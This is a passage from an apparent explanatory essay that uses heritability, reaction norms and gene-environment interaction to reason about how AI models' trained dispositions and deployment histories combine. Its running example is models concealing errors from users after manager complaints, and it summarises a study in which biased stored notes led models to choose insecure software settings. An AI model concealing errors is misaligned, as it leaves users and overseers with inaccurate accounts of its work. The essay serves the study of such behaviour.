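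The most famous example is Turkheimer and colleagues' *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children* (2003). It analyzed the IQ scores of 7-year-old American twins, many from families near or below the poverty line, using a model in which A, C and E could change with the family's socioeconomic status. In impoverished families, shared environment accounted for 60 percent of the variance and genes for almost none. In affluent families, the result was nearly the reverse. Education Week (2003) gives the heritabilities as 0.1 for poor families and 0.72 for affluent ones. Turkheimer told the newspaper that in an adequate environment "your genes start to take over", but that in poor environments they can't.

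A lower share doesn't always mean that genes have less effect, because heritability also falls when other influences vary more. Here, that explanation would require an implausibly wide spread of IQ scores in poor families. If the total variance in affluent families is 100, genes contribute 72. For the same 72 to be only a tenth of the variance in poor families, the total there would have to be 720. The standard deviation would then be about 2.7 times as large, or around 40 IQ points. If the two figures are even roughly right, genetic differences must have had less effect in the poor families.

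Researchers call this pattern the Scarr-Rowe effect. *Parent-offspring resemblance for educational attainment reduces with increased social class* traces the name to Sandra Scarr, who reported the first evidence in the 1970s, and David Rowe, whose team found it again 28 years later. But Eaves and Jinks could not reproduce Scarr's result with a more rigorous statistical analysis, according to *Dyslexia Polygenic Index and Socio-Economic Status Interaction Effects on Reading Skills*.

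Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates later combined data from 24,926 pairs of twins and siblings. Newswise reports that genetic influences on intelligence were stronger among Americans from better-off families, but equally strong at every level of family status in Western Europe and Australia. *When does socioeconomic status (SES) moderate the heritability of IQ?* (Bates, Hansell and colleagues, 2016) also found that family status had no effect on heritability among 1,176 pairs of Australian adolescent twins. One proposed explanation is that good schools and health care are more evenly available in those countries.

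The results for schooling are also mixed. *Interaction of family SES with children's genetic propensity* found no evidence that genes contribute more to educational outcomes when family status is higher. *Aetiologies of basic biliteracy difficulties in Hong Kong Chinese children*, a twin study, found that when family status was higher, genes contributed more to high achievement in reading and writing but less to difficulties with them.

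Turkheimer, in *The Tucker-Drob Bates Meta-analysis*, reads the combined data as broadly supportive and admits some personal attachment to the finding. He also quotes a critic on Twitter who called the 2003 study an extreme outlier. The effect is probably real in the United States, where the combined studies found a moderate one, but the 2003 study's jump from 0.1 to 0.72 probably overstates it. The failures to replicate it abroad also mean that a heritability estimated in one country may be wrong for another.

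### A pilot that hides sensitivity to experience

The same dependence on range could mislead a company that tries out several models before deploying them widely. Suppose training makes the models' average concealment rates differ, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (a variance of 25). Each weekly complaint from a manager about candor also raises the rate, by 10 points in a sensitive set of models and by 1 point in an insensitive set. For simplicity, every model within a set responds equally, and the engineer runs enough tests to make noise negligible.

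In the pilot, the offices are all alike, and weekly complaints vary between them with a standard deviation of only 0.1. For the sensitive models, complaints therefore add a variance of (10 × 0.1)² = 1, and the disposition share is 25/26, or 96 percent. When the company deploys the agents everywhere, the standard deviation of weekly complaints rises to 1. Complaints then add a variance of (10 × 1)² = 100, and the share falls to 25/125, or 20 percent.

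| | Pilot in similar offices | Deployment everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive models | Almost 100% | 96% |
| Sensitive models | 96% | 20% |

A share of 96 percent could therefore come from sensitive models in a narrow pilot or insensitive models in a wide deployment. If all the offices were identical, the share would be 100 percent however sensitive the models were. An engineer who took the pilot's 96 percent as evidence that experience hardly affects these models would underestimate how much they could change in more varied offices.

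Heritability can also be zero for a trait that genes influence. Block imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich growing up in very different environments. Their IQs would differ, but the heritability of IQ would be zero because the clones would have no genetic variation. Similarly, an engineer who tested a thousand copies of a single model would find a disposition share of zero, whatever training had done to the model.

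### Homes and prompts that hardly differ

By late adolescence, unrelated children raised in the same adoptive home are barely more alike in IQ than strangers. This shows that differences among homes in the middle range, such as the number of books or the parents' cultural activities, have little effect on IQ after adolescence. Readers often conclude that upbringing has no effect, but Block points out that the poorest homes are mostly missing from these data, because adoption agencies are selective, as in Sweden.

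Block argues that the low correlations show that ordinary differences within families have a large effect. That doesn't follow from the correlations alone, because unrelated adoptees also have different genes, which could account for much of the difference between them.

The estimates also leave out influences that all the homes have in common. If every family in a study speaks English, differences among families contribute nothing to the variation in children's first language, yet the same children would speak Korean if they had grown up in Seoul. A small C therefore means that differences between the sampled homes mattered little for that trait. Homes outside the sample could still have a large effect.

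Suppose an engineer compares agents under 20 customers' system prompts and finds that the prompts account for 2 percent of the variation in concealment. If all 20 prompts told the agent to be professional and accurate, the result doesn't show how agents would behave under a prompt that told them never to embarrass a client. Before concluding that instructions have little effect, the engineer should add a few prompts that differ as much as real ones might.

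### Traits that everyone has

Block uses the number of fingers and toes as an example of a trait with a genetic origin but very low heritability. Genes code for five on each hand and foot in almost everyone, so most of the variation comes from accidents and problems before birth. The number of heads is an even clearer example, because genes determine it and people don't vary in it at all. Lewontin notes that genetic variance for a trait can be small because genes have little influence on it, or because everyone in the population carries the same version of genes that have a strong influence. Dividing up the variance can't distinguish these possibilities.

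A trait can also be highly heritable because of a social custom. Block gives the example of earrings. When only women wore them, wearing an earring was highly heritable because it was associated with having two X chromosomes. A disposition share can likewise include things that merely accompany a model, such as the default settings in the study of creative ideas.

A heritability figure leaves out values that training gave to every model, which may be its most serious omission in a study of AI systems. Suppose all five models in a test have learned to defer to managers. Half the agents meet a manager who complains about candor, and those agents conceal errors in 40 percent of runs, while the rest conceal them in 3 percent. All the variation is associated with history, so the disposition share is zero. A developer who concluded that training had nothing to do with the concealment could be wrong,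 because a model without the trained deference might have ignored the complaints and concealed errors in 3 percent of runs either way.

Models are quite likely to share values, because developers train them on overlapping data and toward similar goals. To detect a value that all the models share, an engineer needs a model without it, such as a version that the developer fine-tuned to question its managers' instructions.

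### What heritability does show

Lush and other breeders wanted to predict the results of selection, and heritability does that well. The relevant figure is *narrow-sense heritability*, the share of variance that comes from additive gene effects. Multiplying it by the parents' advantage gives the offspring's expected advantage. If a herd of cattle averages 500 kilograms, a farmer breeds from animals that average 540, and heritability is 0.4, the calves should grow to an average of 516 under the same conditions. The farmer doesn't need to know which genes are involved or how they work.

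Someone choosing among models can use the disposition share in a similar way. Suppose a company tries each of many models in one randomly drawn deployment and keeps those that conceal errors 10 points less often than average. If the disposition share is 0.4, fresh copies of the chosen models should conceal errors about 4 points less often than average in new deployments from the same range. The other 6 points came from lucky histories and noise, so people who look only at the test results will tend to expect too much.

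Heritability can also rule out explanations that rely entirely on upbringing. If the assumptions of the twin method hold, the extra resemblance of identical twins shows that genes contribute to a trait, as Barry and colleagues explain. If the trait is anxiety, learning it at home can't be the whole reason that anxious parents have anxious children. In *Beyond Heritability*, Johnson, Turkheimer and colleagues consider the heritability of human behavior so well established that they see little need for more estimates for individual traits, though they still think twin studies are useful.

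Shen and Feldman are more critical. They note that habits passed from parents to children can make heritability estimates misleadingly high, and they agree with Lewontin that heritability is a poor tool for finding causes. The problem of inherited habits most weakens specific figures, such as 0.5, and estimates from ordinary relatives. It does less to weaken the conclusion that genes have some influence, because identical and fraternal twins both learn from their parents. Critics who reject any genetic influence would have to show that unequal environments fully explain why identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins.

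An engineer who assigns histories at random can rule out a purely historical explanation without that dispute. If copies of one model conceal errors at more similar rates than different models do, by more than chance would produce, then the weights or something else that comes with the model must contribute.

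## When the effect of experience depends on the model

An engineer who finds that the weights and the deployment history both contribute to concealment still has to find out how they combine. Six months of a manager's complaints may add about the same amount of concealment to every model. Or one model may ignore the complaints while another changes a great deal, in which case the average effect describes neither model.

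The uneven case is gene-environment interaction, which geneticists describe with a *reaction norm*, the list or curve of outcomes that one genotype gives across environments. A model has a reaction norm too, namely its measured behavior after each of several kinds of history. Suppose an engineer gives copies of two models three months with either friendly or hostile users, then measures how far each copy's score on a test of values has shifted:

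| | Friendly users | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 0 points | 20 points |

Each row is a reaction norm. If the engineer plotted the rows as lines, model A's would be flat and model B's would slope. Parallel lines would mean that the two models respond equally to hostile users, and any difference in slope is an interaction.

### Interaction in the numbers and in the mechanism

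A statistical interaction means only that effects aren't additive on the scale the analyst uses, so it can disappear on another scale. Suppose complaints raise model A's concealment rate from 1 to 3 percent and model B's from 10 to 30 percent. The increase is 2 percentage points for model A and 20 for model B, ten times as large. But the rate triples in both models, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. A company that pays for each concealed error will care about the percentage points, while a researcher studying how complaints work may find the ratio more useful.

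Joint causation concerns how an outcome comes about, which Lewontin illustrates with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can divide the credit by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick tells us nothing about who deserves how much credit, because neither man builds any wall without the other.

Causes can work jointly without any statistical interaction. Suppose a model's concealment rate equals its sensitivity multiplied by the number of complaints it has encountered. If either is zero, there is no concealment, so each cause needs the other. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so an analyst who took logarithms of the nonzero rates would find that the two effects simply add.

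Conversely, effects that simply add can look like an interaction if the test misses small changes. Suppose model B starts 20 points more inclined to conceal than model A, hostile users add 20 points to either model, and the test registers only the points above 20. Model A's true inclination is 0 without hostile users and 20 with them, while model B's is 20 and 40. The test would show 0, 0, 0 and 20, as in the table above. To find out whether only model B reacts to hostile users, the engineer would need a more sensitive test, such as one that can detect a change from 1 to 5 concealments in 10,000 runs.

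If model A is more candid than model B after friendly histories but less candid after hostile ones, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can make the effect of history the same for both models, because their order would still reverse.

### One mechanism and three sets of percentages

Suppose the hostile-users table holds exactly, with no noise. Half the deployed copies run model B, the company assigns histories at random, and a proportion *p* of the histories is hostile.

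Model B's average shift is then 20*p* points and model A's is 0. Each is 10*p* points from the overall average, so the variance due to the model is 100*p*². The average shift is 10 points among copies that met hostile users, since half of them run model B, and 0 among copies that didn't. A proportion *p* of copies met hostile users, so the variance due to history is 100*p*(1 − *p*).

The total variance comes from the individual copies. A copy shifts by 20 points with probability *p*/2 and otherwise by 0, which gives 400 × (*p*/2) × (1 − *p*/2), or 200*p* − 100*p*². Subtracting the model and history parts leaves an interaction variance of 100*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing each part by the total gives:

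model share = *p* / (2 − *p*)

history share = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

interaction share = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

| Hostile histories | Total variance | Model | History | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 75 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 99 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The mechanism is the same in all three rows. A copy shifts by 20 points if it runs Model B and meets hostile users, and otherwise it doesn't shift. But an engineer at a company with few hostile users would conclude that the model hardly matters, while an engineer at a company with many would conclude that it matters most. When nearly every copy meets hostile users, whether a copy shifts depends mainly on which model it runs.

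The last row is especially misleading because the interaction accounts for only 9 percent of the variance, and many analysts would drop a term that small, even though every shift in the data required both model B and hostile users.

The mix of models matters in the same way. If a proportion *b* of copies run model B, the model's share becomes *p*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *bp*), the history's share *b*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *bp*), and the interaction's share (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)/(1 − *bp*). With half the histories hostile, raising model B's share of the copies from 50 to 90 percent raises the history share from 33 to 82 percent. Experience would then seem to be what matters, but only because the company had bought more copies of the sensitive model.

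### Lewontin's argument

Lewontin's general argument, made in 1974, starts from the replacement question that geneticists ask, which is how far an individual falls from the average. They treat that distance as the sum of four parts: the genotype's average minus the population's, the environment's average minus the population's, an interaction term, and noise.

A genotype's average trait value is taken over the environments in the population, and an environment's average is taken over the genotypes. If the mix of environments changes, the genotype averages and the genetic variance change too. The variance associated with genes therefore depends partly on environments, and vice versa. For this reason, Lewontin calls the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

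Removing one component of the variance doesn't always lower the total, though people tend to assume it would because the components add up to it. Lewontin criticizes Jensen for explaining genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. With 10 percent hostile users, the total variance in the example is 19. It would fall to 0 if the company gave every copy a friendly history, but rise to 100 if it gave every copy a hostile one, because half the copies would shift by 20 points and half wouldn't. Standardizing the model could also lower or raise the variance, to 0 if every copy ran model A or to 36 if every copy ran model B. To predict the result, the company would need to know both models' reaction norms and which model or history it was going to standardize on.

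Lewontin allows one exception, which is when reaction norms are parallel. The gap between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so a gap measured in one population holds in others. The shares of variance would still depend on the range of environments, as in the pilot example, but the effects themselves would not.

The dispute therefore depends on how close to parallel real reaction norms are. Lewontin thinks researchers assume parallel norms for poor reasons. One is that adding effects is the simplest hypothesis, which he calls a prejudice. Another is that it is a reasonable first approximation, but this holds only near the population's average. A third is that some researchers looked for an interaction and found a small one, but a study within the usual range of environments can easily miss a large interaction outside it, just as the 9 percent above is consistent with a mechanism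 that is all interaction. Lewontin also objects to a diagram by Jensen in which children with higher-scoring genotypes stay ahead in every environment and the gap widens as environments get richer, saying there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for it.

He acknowledged that there wasn't much evidence on the other side either. His main example is a 1944 study by Dobzhansky and Spassky, which measured how well fruit fly larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees Celsius. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most of the lines plotting survival against temperature crossed. The flies had been inbred to carry two identical copies of one chromosome, which is unusual, so the study shows that such crossings occur but not how common they are among ordinary flies.

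Lewontin's argument shows that nobody can learn from the shares of variance alone whether the norms are parallel. It doesn't justify his conclusion that geneticists should give up estimating those shares in humans. If the norms are nearly parallel over the range that matters, the estimates are useful, and breeders have long relied on them.

From the opposite direction, the philosopher of biology Peter Taylor (2006) objects in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* that reaction norms drawn against one smooth variable, such as temperature, make the problem look too easy. Two farms or two families differ in many ways, and the differences that matter for one genotype may not matter for another. Similarly, an engineer who plots concealment against the number of hostile messages would miss the real cause if it were a change in deadlines. It would be safer to replay whole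 histories and record each model's behavior after each one. This gives a list instead of a curve, but it doesn't require guessing which part of a history matters.

### Differences that ordinary conditions hide

In one of Lewontin's diagrams, the lines are close together and nearly flat over a middle range of environments and spread apart outside it. This pattern is called *canalization*. Within the middle range, which corresponds to the environments the species has most often encountered, development produces much the same phenotype despite differences in genes and environment. In a new environment, genetic differences that had no visible effect begin to affect the phenotype, and its variance rises sharply.

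Developers may produce something similar when they train models to behave well in the situations they anticipate and then test them in much the same situations. Suppose five models all mention the billing error in 97 of 100 runs before release. Their trained dispositions may be similar, or may differ greatly in ways that appear only after months of complaints. The test can't show which is true, because it covers only situations in which training made the models behave alike.

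Jeong applies the idea to Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which behaved almost identically across the conditions of a simulated economy. Jeong hypothesizes that intensive training on human ratings canalized the model. Even if this is correct, similar behavior across the tested conditions is not evidence of stability outside them, because a canalized genotype's reaction norm is flat only within its usual range of environments.

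### Maze-bright rats and identical mice

The best-known animal example concerns two lines of laboratory rats that breeders had selected for good and poor performance in mazes. In Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, of these rats, young animals from both lines grew up in one of three settings. Some lived in groups with many objects to explore, some in groups in a bare cage, which was the normal laboratory condition, and some in a restricted setting. The table gives the average number of errors they later made:

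| | Restricted | Normal | Enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze-bright rats | 169.7 | 117.0 | 111.2 |
| Maze-dull rats | 169.5 | 164.0 | 119.7 |
| Gap | −0.2 | 47.0 | 8.5 |

Enrichment helped the dull rats a great deal and the bright rats hardly at all, while restriction harmed the bright rats and made little difference to the dull ones. The gap between the lines averages about 18 errors over the three settings, which doesn't match the gap in any one of them. A researcher who had used only normal cages would have found a large, reliable difference between the lines and no sign that either richer or poorer housing could remove most of it.

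Cooper and Zubek report that the gap of 8.5 errors between the enriched groups was not statistically significant, but their test statistic implies a margin of error of about 21 errors either way. The gap probably shrank but may not have disappeared. The mazes may also have been poor at distinguishing rats at either extreme of ability. If even a very able rat makes about 110 errors on them, the bright rats had little room to improve, and part of the interaction comes from the mazes.

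The environments in the rat study differed on purpose, but in *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Doug Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek tried to make theirs identical. They tested several inbred strains of mice, and one strain with a disabled gene, on six behaviors at the same time in three laboratories. Mice within an inbred strain are almost as alike genetically as identical twins. The researchers also matched the equipment, the procedures and many features of the mice's surroundings.

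The strains differed markedly on every behavior, but results also varied by laboratory, and on some tests so did the size of the difference between strains. According to a later review by MacKay and Anholt (2007), these tests measured how much the mice moved around, how much more they moved after cocaine, and how they behaved in a raised maze. Crabbe's main point in the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004) is that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify the environmental cause. This supports Taylor's complaint, because nobody knew what variable to put on the horizontal axis.

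The mouse results also limit how far we should push Lewontin's argument. MacKay and Anholt describe follow-up work by Wahlsten's team, which found that differences between strains held up across places and over decades. Interactions were widespread, but they averaged only 17 percent of the size of the main effects for movement and 18 percent for alcohol preference, so a main effect was a fairly good guide within that range of environments. The interaction was much larger in the dull and bright rats, which isn't surprising, because breeders had selected them for a single performance under a single condition and the experimenters then chose extreme housing.

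### The serotonin gene and stressful lives

Research on depression shows that interactions are also easy to find where none exist. A stretch of DNA near the gene for the serotonin transporter comes in a short and a long version. The transporter is a protein that takes the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells, and the short version seems to make cells produce less of it. *Depression research* describes a 2003 study of 847 New Zealanders in which Avshalom Caspi and colleagues found that people with the short version were more likely to become depressed after events such as losing a job or getting divorced.

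The result suggested why some people cope with a divorce and others don't, and many teams looked for similar interactions with other genes. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* lists the results of pooling studies of the original interaction. An analysis of 5 studies and another of 14 found no interaction. In 2014, an analysis of 81 studies found one, with a probability of less than one in a million that chance alone would produce it. A later update covering 51,449 participants put the odds ratio at 1.18, which is a small but statistically clear effect.

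These positive results are weaker than they look, because pooling published studies also pools their flaws. A team can measure stress by recent events or by childhood ones, require one copy of the short version or two, and analyze men and women separately. Teams that find an interaction in one of these analyses are more likely to publish. If many small studies lean the same way for that reason, combining them produces a very small p-value even though the interaction doesn't exist.

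Another group of researchers avoided part of this problem by reanalyzing the original data from each participating study. They concluded that if the interaction exists, it is modest and doesn't hold generally. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, gives most weight to that analysis and to a very large study of people in two genetic databanks. Neither found that the gene variant was associated with depression or that it interacted with stress. The lack of an interaction matters more here, because a variant that has an effect only under stress might have almost none on average.

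*Genome-wide stress sensitivity moderates the stress-depression relationship* later defended the 2003 paper. It used data from a large American survey and replaced the single gene with a score that combines variants across the whole genome. It found that the score predicted how strongly stress was linked to depression. This is some evidence that people differ genetically in their sensitivity to stress, but it doesn't support the original claim about one variant.

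An engineer could easily repeat the mistake. With 5 features of a deployment history and 20 questions about values, there are 100 possible interactions between model and history, and about 5 of them would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The engineer should choose which interaction to test before running the experiment, and then repeat the test on fresh copies.

Unequal noise can also create a false interaction. *Bias in Method-of-Moments Heritability Estimation Under Model Misspecification* (Gal, Sankararaman and Rosset, 2026) proves this for a widely used method for estimating interactions from DNA. Suppose people under stress vary more in mood for non-genetic reasons. If the statistical model allows genetic effects to change with stress but assumes constant noise, it will count some of the extra variation as interaction, even if genes have the same effect on everyone.

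One solution is to let the amount of noise differ between environments in the analysis. Another is to use only comparisons between different people, because the noise in one person's score is unrelated to the noise in another's. In the same way, hostile users might make every model's answers more erratic. With only a few test runs per model, the models would then seem to differ more after hostile histories. If the differences are real, separate copies of the same model with the same history will agree with each other.

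### How twin models misfile interaction

The standard twin model has no term for the interaction between genes and environment, so the interaction is counted in A if the twins share the environment and in E if they don't. *Unmodeled GxE and rGE* sets out the algebra, following the statistical geneticist Shaun Purcell. Each twin's score gets a fourth term, the product of the twin's genetic and home influences, with variance I.

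Identical twins have the same genes and the same home, so they have the same product, and I counts in full toward their correlation. Fraternal twins have the same home but are only half alike in additive genetic effects, so half of I counts. The two correlations become:

rMZ = A + C + I

rDZ = A/2 + C + I/2

Falconer's formula doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. The result is A + I, where A is the share of variance due to additive genes and I is the share due to interaction between genes and the shared environment. The interaction counts as genetic because it produces the same pattern of resemblance between twins as additive genes do.

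If genes interact with individual experience instead, the interaction contributes nothing to either twin correlation. Identical twins have the same genes but unrelated individual experiences, so the product of genes and experience in one twin is unrelated to the product in the other. The interaction makes identical twins less alike, as noise does, so it is counted as part of E.

For the anxiety questionnaire, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, the formula gave A = 0.50, C = 0.10 and E = 0.40. All three of the following populations would produce those correlations:

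| Source of variance | No interaction | Genes interact with home | Genes interact with individual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Home | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Everything else | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Studying more twins would not help us choose between these columns, because their predicted correlations are identical. Even if the equal environments assumption holds, a heritability of 0.50 may include a large contribution from homes that affect some genotypes but not others. *Detecting genotype–environment interaction in monozygotic twin data* explains in more technical terms that interaction of either kind makes the usual heritability figure hard to interpret.

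Other kinds of relatives can separate some of these. Taylor's *Gene-free quantitative genetics* derives the twin formulas from trials in which farmers grow several crop varieties at several locations, and reaches the same result without assuming anything about genes. What twin researchers call heritability is the variance of varieties plus the variance of the interaction. We can isolate the interaction by taking the correlation of identical twins raised together and subtracting the correlations of identical twins raised apart and of unrelated children raised together. This gives 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in the population where genes interact with the home, and 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0 in the other two.

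The calculation requires placement in random homes, which real adoptions only approximate. For IQ, the correlation of about 0.76 among separated twins would leave at most 0.24 of the variance for interaction, homes, individual experience and error together, though only within the fairly narrow range of homes those twins grew up in. An engineer can do the same subtraction with copies of a model, as in the earlier example with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and can assign the copies to environments at random.

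Another approach is to measure the environment. *Variance Components Models for Gene–Environment Interaction in Twin Analysis* (Purcell, 2002) describes dividing twins into those exposed to something, such as a stressful event, and those who weren't. Researchers estimate A, C and E for each group, then force the estimates to be equal and check how much worse the model fits. Turkheimer's study of family income used a similar method. This approach works only for environments that researchers measured, so an interaction with anything else remains hidden in A or E.

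Researchers can also look for hidden interactions using identical twins alone. These twins differ only because of E, so if pairs with high average scores differ more than pairs with low ones, sensitivity to individual experience may depend on genotype. But many questionnaires have a floor, and twins who both score near zero can't differ by much. This scale problem produces the same pattern even without any interaction in the underlying trait.

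### Evidence from language models

Dabas and colleagues' study of stored notes can also be read as an experiment on reaction norms. The researchers ran each model on each task five times with no stored notes, five times with neutral notes and five times with biased notes, which revealed a trait such as impatience. They counted how many important software settings moved from the no-notes value to a worse one.

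Biased notes had a large main effect. As given earlier, the rates were 5 to 12 percent with neutral notes and 38 to 83 percent with biased ones. But the size of the increase depended on the model, from 33 percentage points for the least affected to 78, more than twice as much, for the most affected.

The pattern resembles canalization, because the models were only 7 points apart with neutral notes and 45 points apart with biased ones. Part of this could come from the scale, since rates near zero leave little room for differences. Odds are a fairer comparison, and the highest odds were about 2.6 times the lowest with neutral notes and 8 times the lowest with biased notes. The gap still widened a great deal, so the scale probably doesn't explain all of it.

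The gap between models also depended on which notes they received. Because the notes and the tasks sometimes used the same words, such as "quick", Dabas and colleagues gave two models notes written for other tasks. The effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.742 to 0.632, or 85 percent of the original, while the effect on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.430 to 0.177, or 41 percent. Gemini was 1.7 times as sensitive as GPT-5.4 with the original notes and 3.6 times as sensitive with the exchanged notes. A single number for each model's "sensitivity to memory" would therefore be as misleading as the average gap between the bright and dull rats.

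The number of biased notes was a poor guide to their effect, since even a small fraction could produce nearly the full change. The effect also depended on the tool. In a check on real software, a similar procedure produced the effect in 42 of 50 tools that an automated scan had flagged as vulnerable and in 3 of 50 that it had not.

The analysis of Llama 3.3's internal activity illustrates joint causation. Biased notes pushed that activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for example, careless about risk. Training gave the model that direction and the notes pushed its activity along it, so neither alone would have produced the bad setting.

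The researchers had refined the tasks to get the largest effect from GPT-5.2, but most of the other models reacted more strongly, so the effect wasn't specific to GPT-5.2. The outcome measured was the model's choice of software settings, which may reflect a mistaken guess about what the user wants rather than a change in its values.

Jeong tested directly for an interaction in a simulated economy, which is the basis of the paper's Four Shell Model. Agents traded, negotiated and managed resources, and those that ran out did not survive. Jeong ran four models (EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) in 720 agents that made 24,923 decisions, and varied conditions such as language, starting position and the character each agent played.

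An analysis of survival rates by model and language tested each factor with an *F* statistic, which compares the variation associated with the factor to the leftover noise and is about 1 if the factor has no effect. For the model, *F* was 9.20, which chance would produce about once in 20,000 times. The result for language alone was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.235). For the interaction between model and language, *F* was 2.99, which chance would produce about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.039). An analyst who averaged over the four models could therefore have concluded that language didn't matter, even though its effect differed between them.

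The characters produced a larger difference. Mistral survived in 95 percent of cases when it played a citizen and 15 percent when it played a merchant, while Haiku's survival rate hardly changed across characters.

The interaction with language is much less secure than the effect of the model. Its p-value of 0.039 is just under the usual threshold, and in an experiment with several conditions and measures, such a result could easily turn up by chance, as the serotonin studies showed. Four models are too few to say how models in general vary in their sensitivity. AI systems did the quantitative analysis, and one reported index doesn't match its definition. Jeong defines a model's sensitivity to character as the difference between its best and worst survival rates, which can't exceed 100 percentage points, but gives Mistral a value of 950.

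Survival in a trading game is also a poor measure of values, since an agent can fail because it trades badly. The shares of variation are specific to the game, as Lewontin would expect. Jeong reports that starting position explained up to 49.5 percent of the variation in behavior, more than any other single factor. If the simulation had given every agent a similar starting position, that figure would have been close to zero, even if the four models reacted to position exactly as they did before.

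## When a disposition shapes the experience that follows

In the experiments Lewontin drew on, the researcher chose each genotype's environment, such as the temperature for fruit fly larvae. People have some choice of environment, and Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, compares them to a plant whose genes affect how sandy its soil is. A reaction norm would show how that plant grows in each kind of soil, but not which soil it will end up in.

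Geneticists use the term *gene-environment correlation* when people with different genotypes tend to live in different environments, because people inherit, evoke or choose their surroundings. For example, some people's genes might make them more likely to divorce. If their genes instead made divorce more depressing when it happened, that would be a gene-environment interaction.

### Three kinds of gene-environment correlation

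Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin (1977) proposed three kinds of genotype-environment correlation in *Genotype-environment interaction and correlation in the analysis of human behavior*. Scarr and McCartney (1983) built these into a theory of child development in *How People Make Their Own Environments*.

In a *passive* correlation, parents supply both the genes and a matching home, and the child does nothing to bring the two together. For example, musical parents may pass on some talent and also own a piano.

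In an *evocative* correlation, called reactive in the 1977 paper, other people respond to a trait that the child's genes influence. Scarr and McCartney think smiling, active babies probably get more attention than solemn, passive ones. People can also respond in ways that counteract the trait, as when parents become stricter with an aggressive child.

In an *active* correlation, people look for surroundings that suit them, which Scarr and McCartney call niche-picking. A musical child may join a choir or listen more closely to the radio. Scarr and McCartney consider this the most powerful of the three kinds, and expect it to grow with age while the passive kind fades, because infants can't seek out surroundings for themselves.

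In twin studies, a passive correlation counts as shared environment, as in the earlier example of parents who buy books, but evocative and active correlations usually count as genetic. This is because identical twins tend to draw more similar responses from others and make more similar choices than fraternal twins do, and additive genes produce the same pattern of resemblance.

Suppose genes alone would give children's scores a standard deviation of 4 points, and each point of genetic advantage leads a child into surroundings that add another half point. The standard deviation becomes 6, and the variance rises from 16 to 36. A twin study would attribute all of that variance to genes, although 20 of the 36 would disappear if every child had the same surroundings.

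Researchers can also treat a person's environment as a trait and estimate its heritability. Plomin (2014), in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*, cites a review of 55 studies in which 35 measures of the environment had an average heritability of 27 percent. In another review, of 32 studies of parenting, the average was 23 percent. Block describes an odd result from a questionnaire, in which the heritability of having had one's back rubbed in the past year was 92 percent for men and 21 percent for women. Presumably genes influenced some other trait in the men, which affected how often they got back rubs.

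These findings weaken a common kind of evidence about parenting. If warm parents have calm children, the warmth may have calmed the children, or calm children may be easier to be warm to. But some environmental effects remain after accounting for genetics. Plomin cites a study of chaotic households, which found some genetic influence on the chaos but concluded that the chaos's effect on children's later disruptive behavior was environmental.

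### Red hair and the meaning of "genetic"

Block borrows an extreme case from *Inequality* (Jencks, Smith and colleagues, 1972). In an imaginary culture, adults regularly beat red-haired children over the head and treat all other children well. The beatings lower their IQs. Identical twins always have the same hair color, so either both are beaten or neither is, whatever family they grow up in. Fraternal twins often differ in hair color. A twin study would therefore find that IQ had become more heritable.

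If 4 percent of children had red hair and the beatings lowered each of their IQs by 20 points, the beatings would add about 15 to a variance of 225, or roughly 6 percent of the new total. That 6 percent would count as genetic in the twin study, even though ending the beatings would remove it. A society that kept red-haired children out of school would produce the same pattern in reading scores.

Geneticists have disagreed about whether this is a mistake. Plomin recalls Roberts writing in 1967 that "it matters not one whit" whether genes act through the external environment or through, say, ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. John Loehlin replied in the 1977 paper that "in practice it often matters quite a few whits", especially to anyone who wants to intervene. Changing how parents behave, for example, is very different from altering ribosomes.

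Block adds that researchers don't apply Roberts's rule consistently. If they discovered the beatings, they would surely stop counting the effect as genetic. But they count other indirect effects as genetic, either because they haven't identified them or because the effects seem deserved, as when a bright child gets more out of school. What counts as genetic thus depends partly on what researchers know and think is fair. The objection is strongest against people who treat heritability as a limit on how much a change of environment could do. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict scores within the same society, because the beatings would still affect scores there.

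### How a small difference can grow

In 2001, the economist William Dickens and James Flynn proposed a model in which IQ can be highly heritable and still rise as quickly as it did among young Dutch men, whose scores Flynn had shown to rise 21 points in 30 years. These two facts seem hard to reconcile. If differences in environment explain so little of the variation between people at one time, it seems implausible that the environment could change enough to raise everyone's scores that much.

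They use basketball as an example. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than others enjoys the game more, plays more often, gets picked for a team and then gets coaching. Each step improves the child's play, which leads to the next step. After some years, the child is far better than the original advantage alone would have made them.

Suppose two children differ genetically by an amount worth 3 points on a test each year. Suppose also that each point by which one child leads this year gets that child into better surroundings, such as harder books and keener friends, worth 0.8 of a point next year. Then:

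next year's gap = 3 + 0.8 × this year's gap

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
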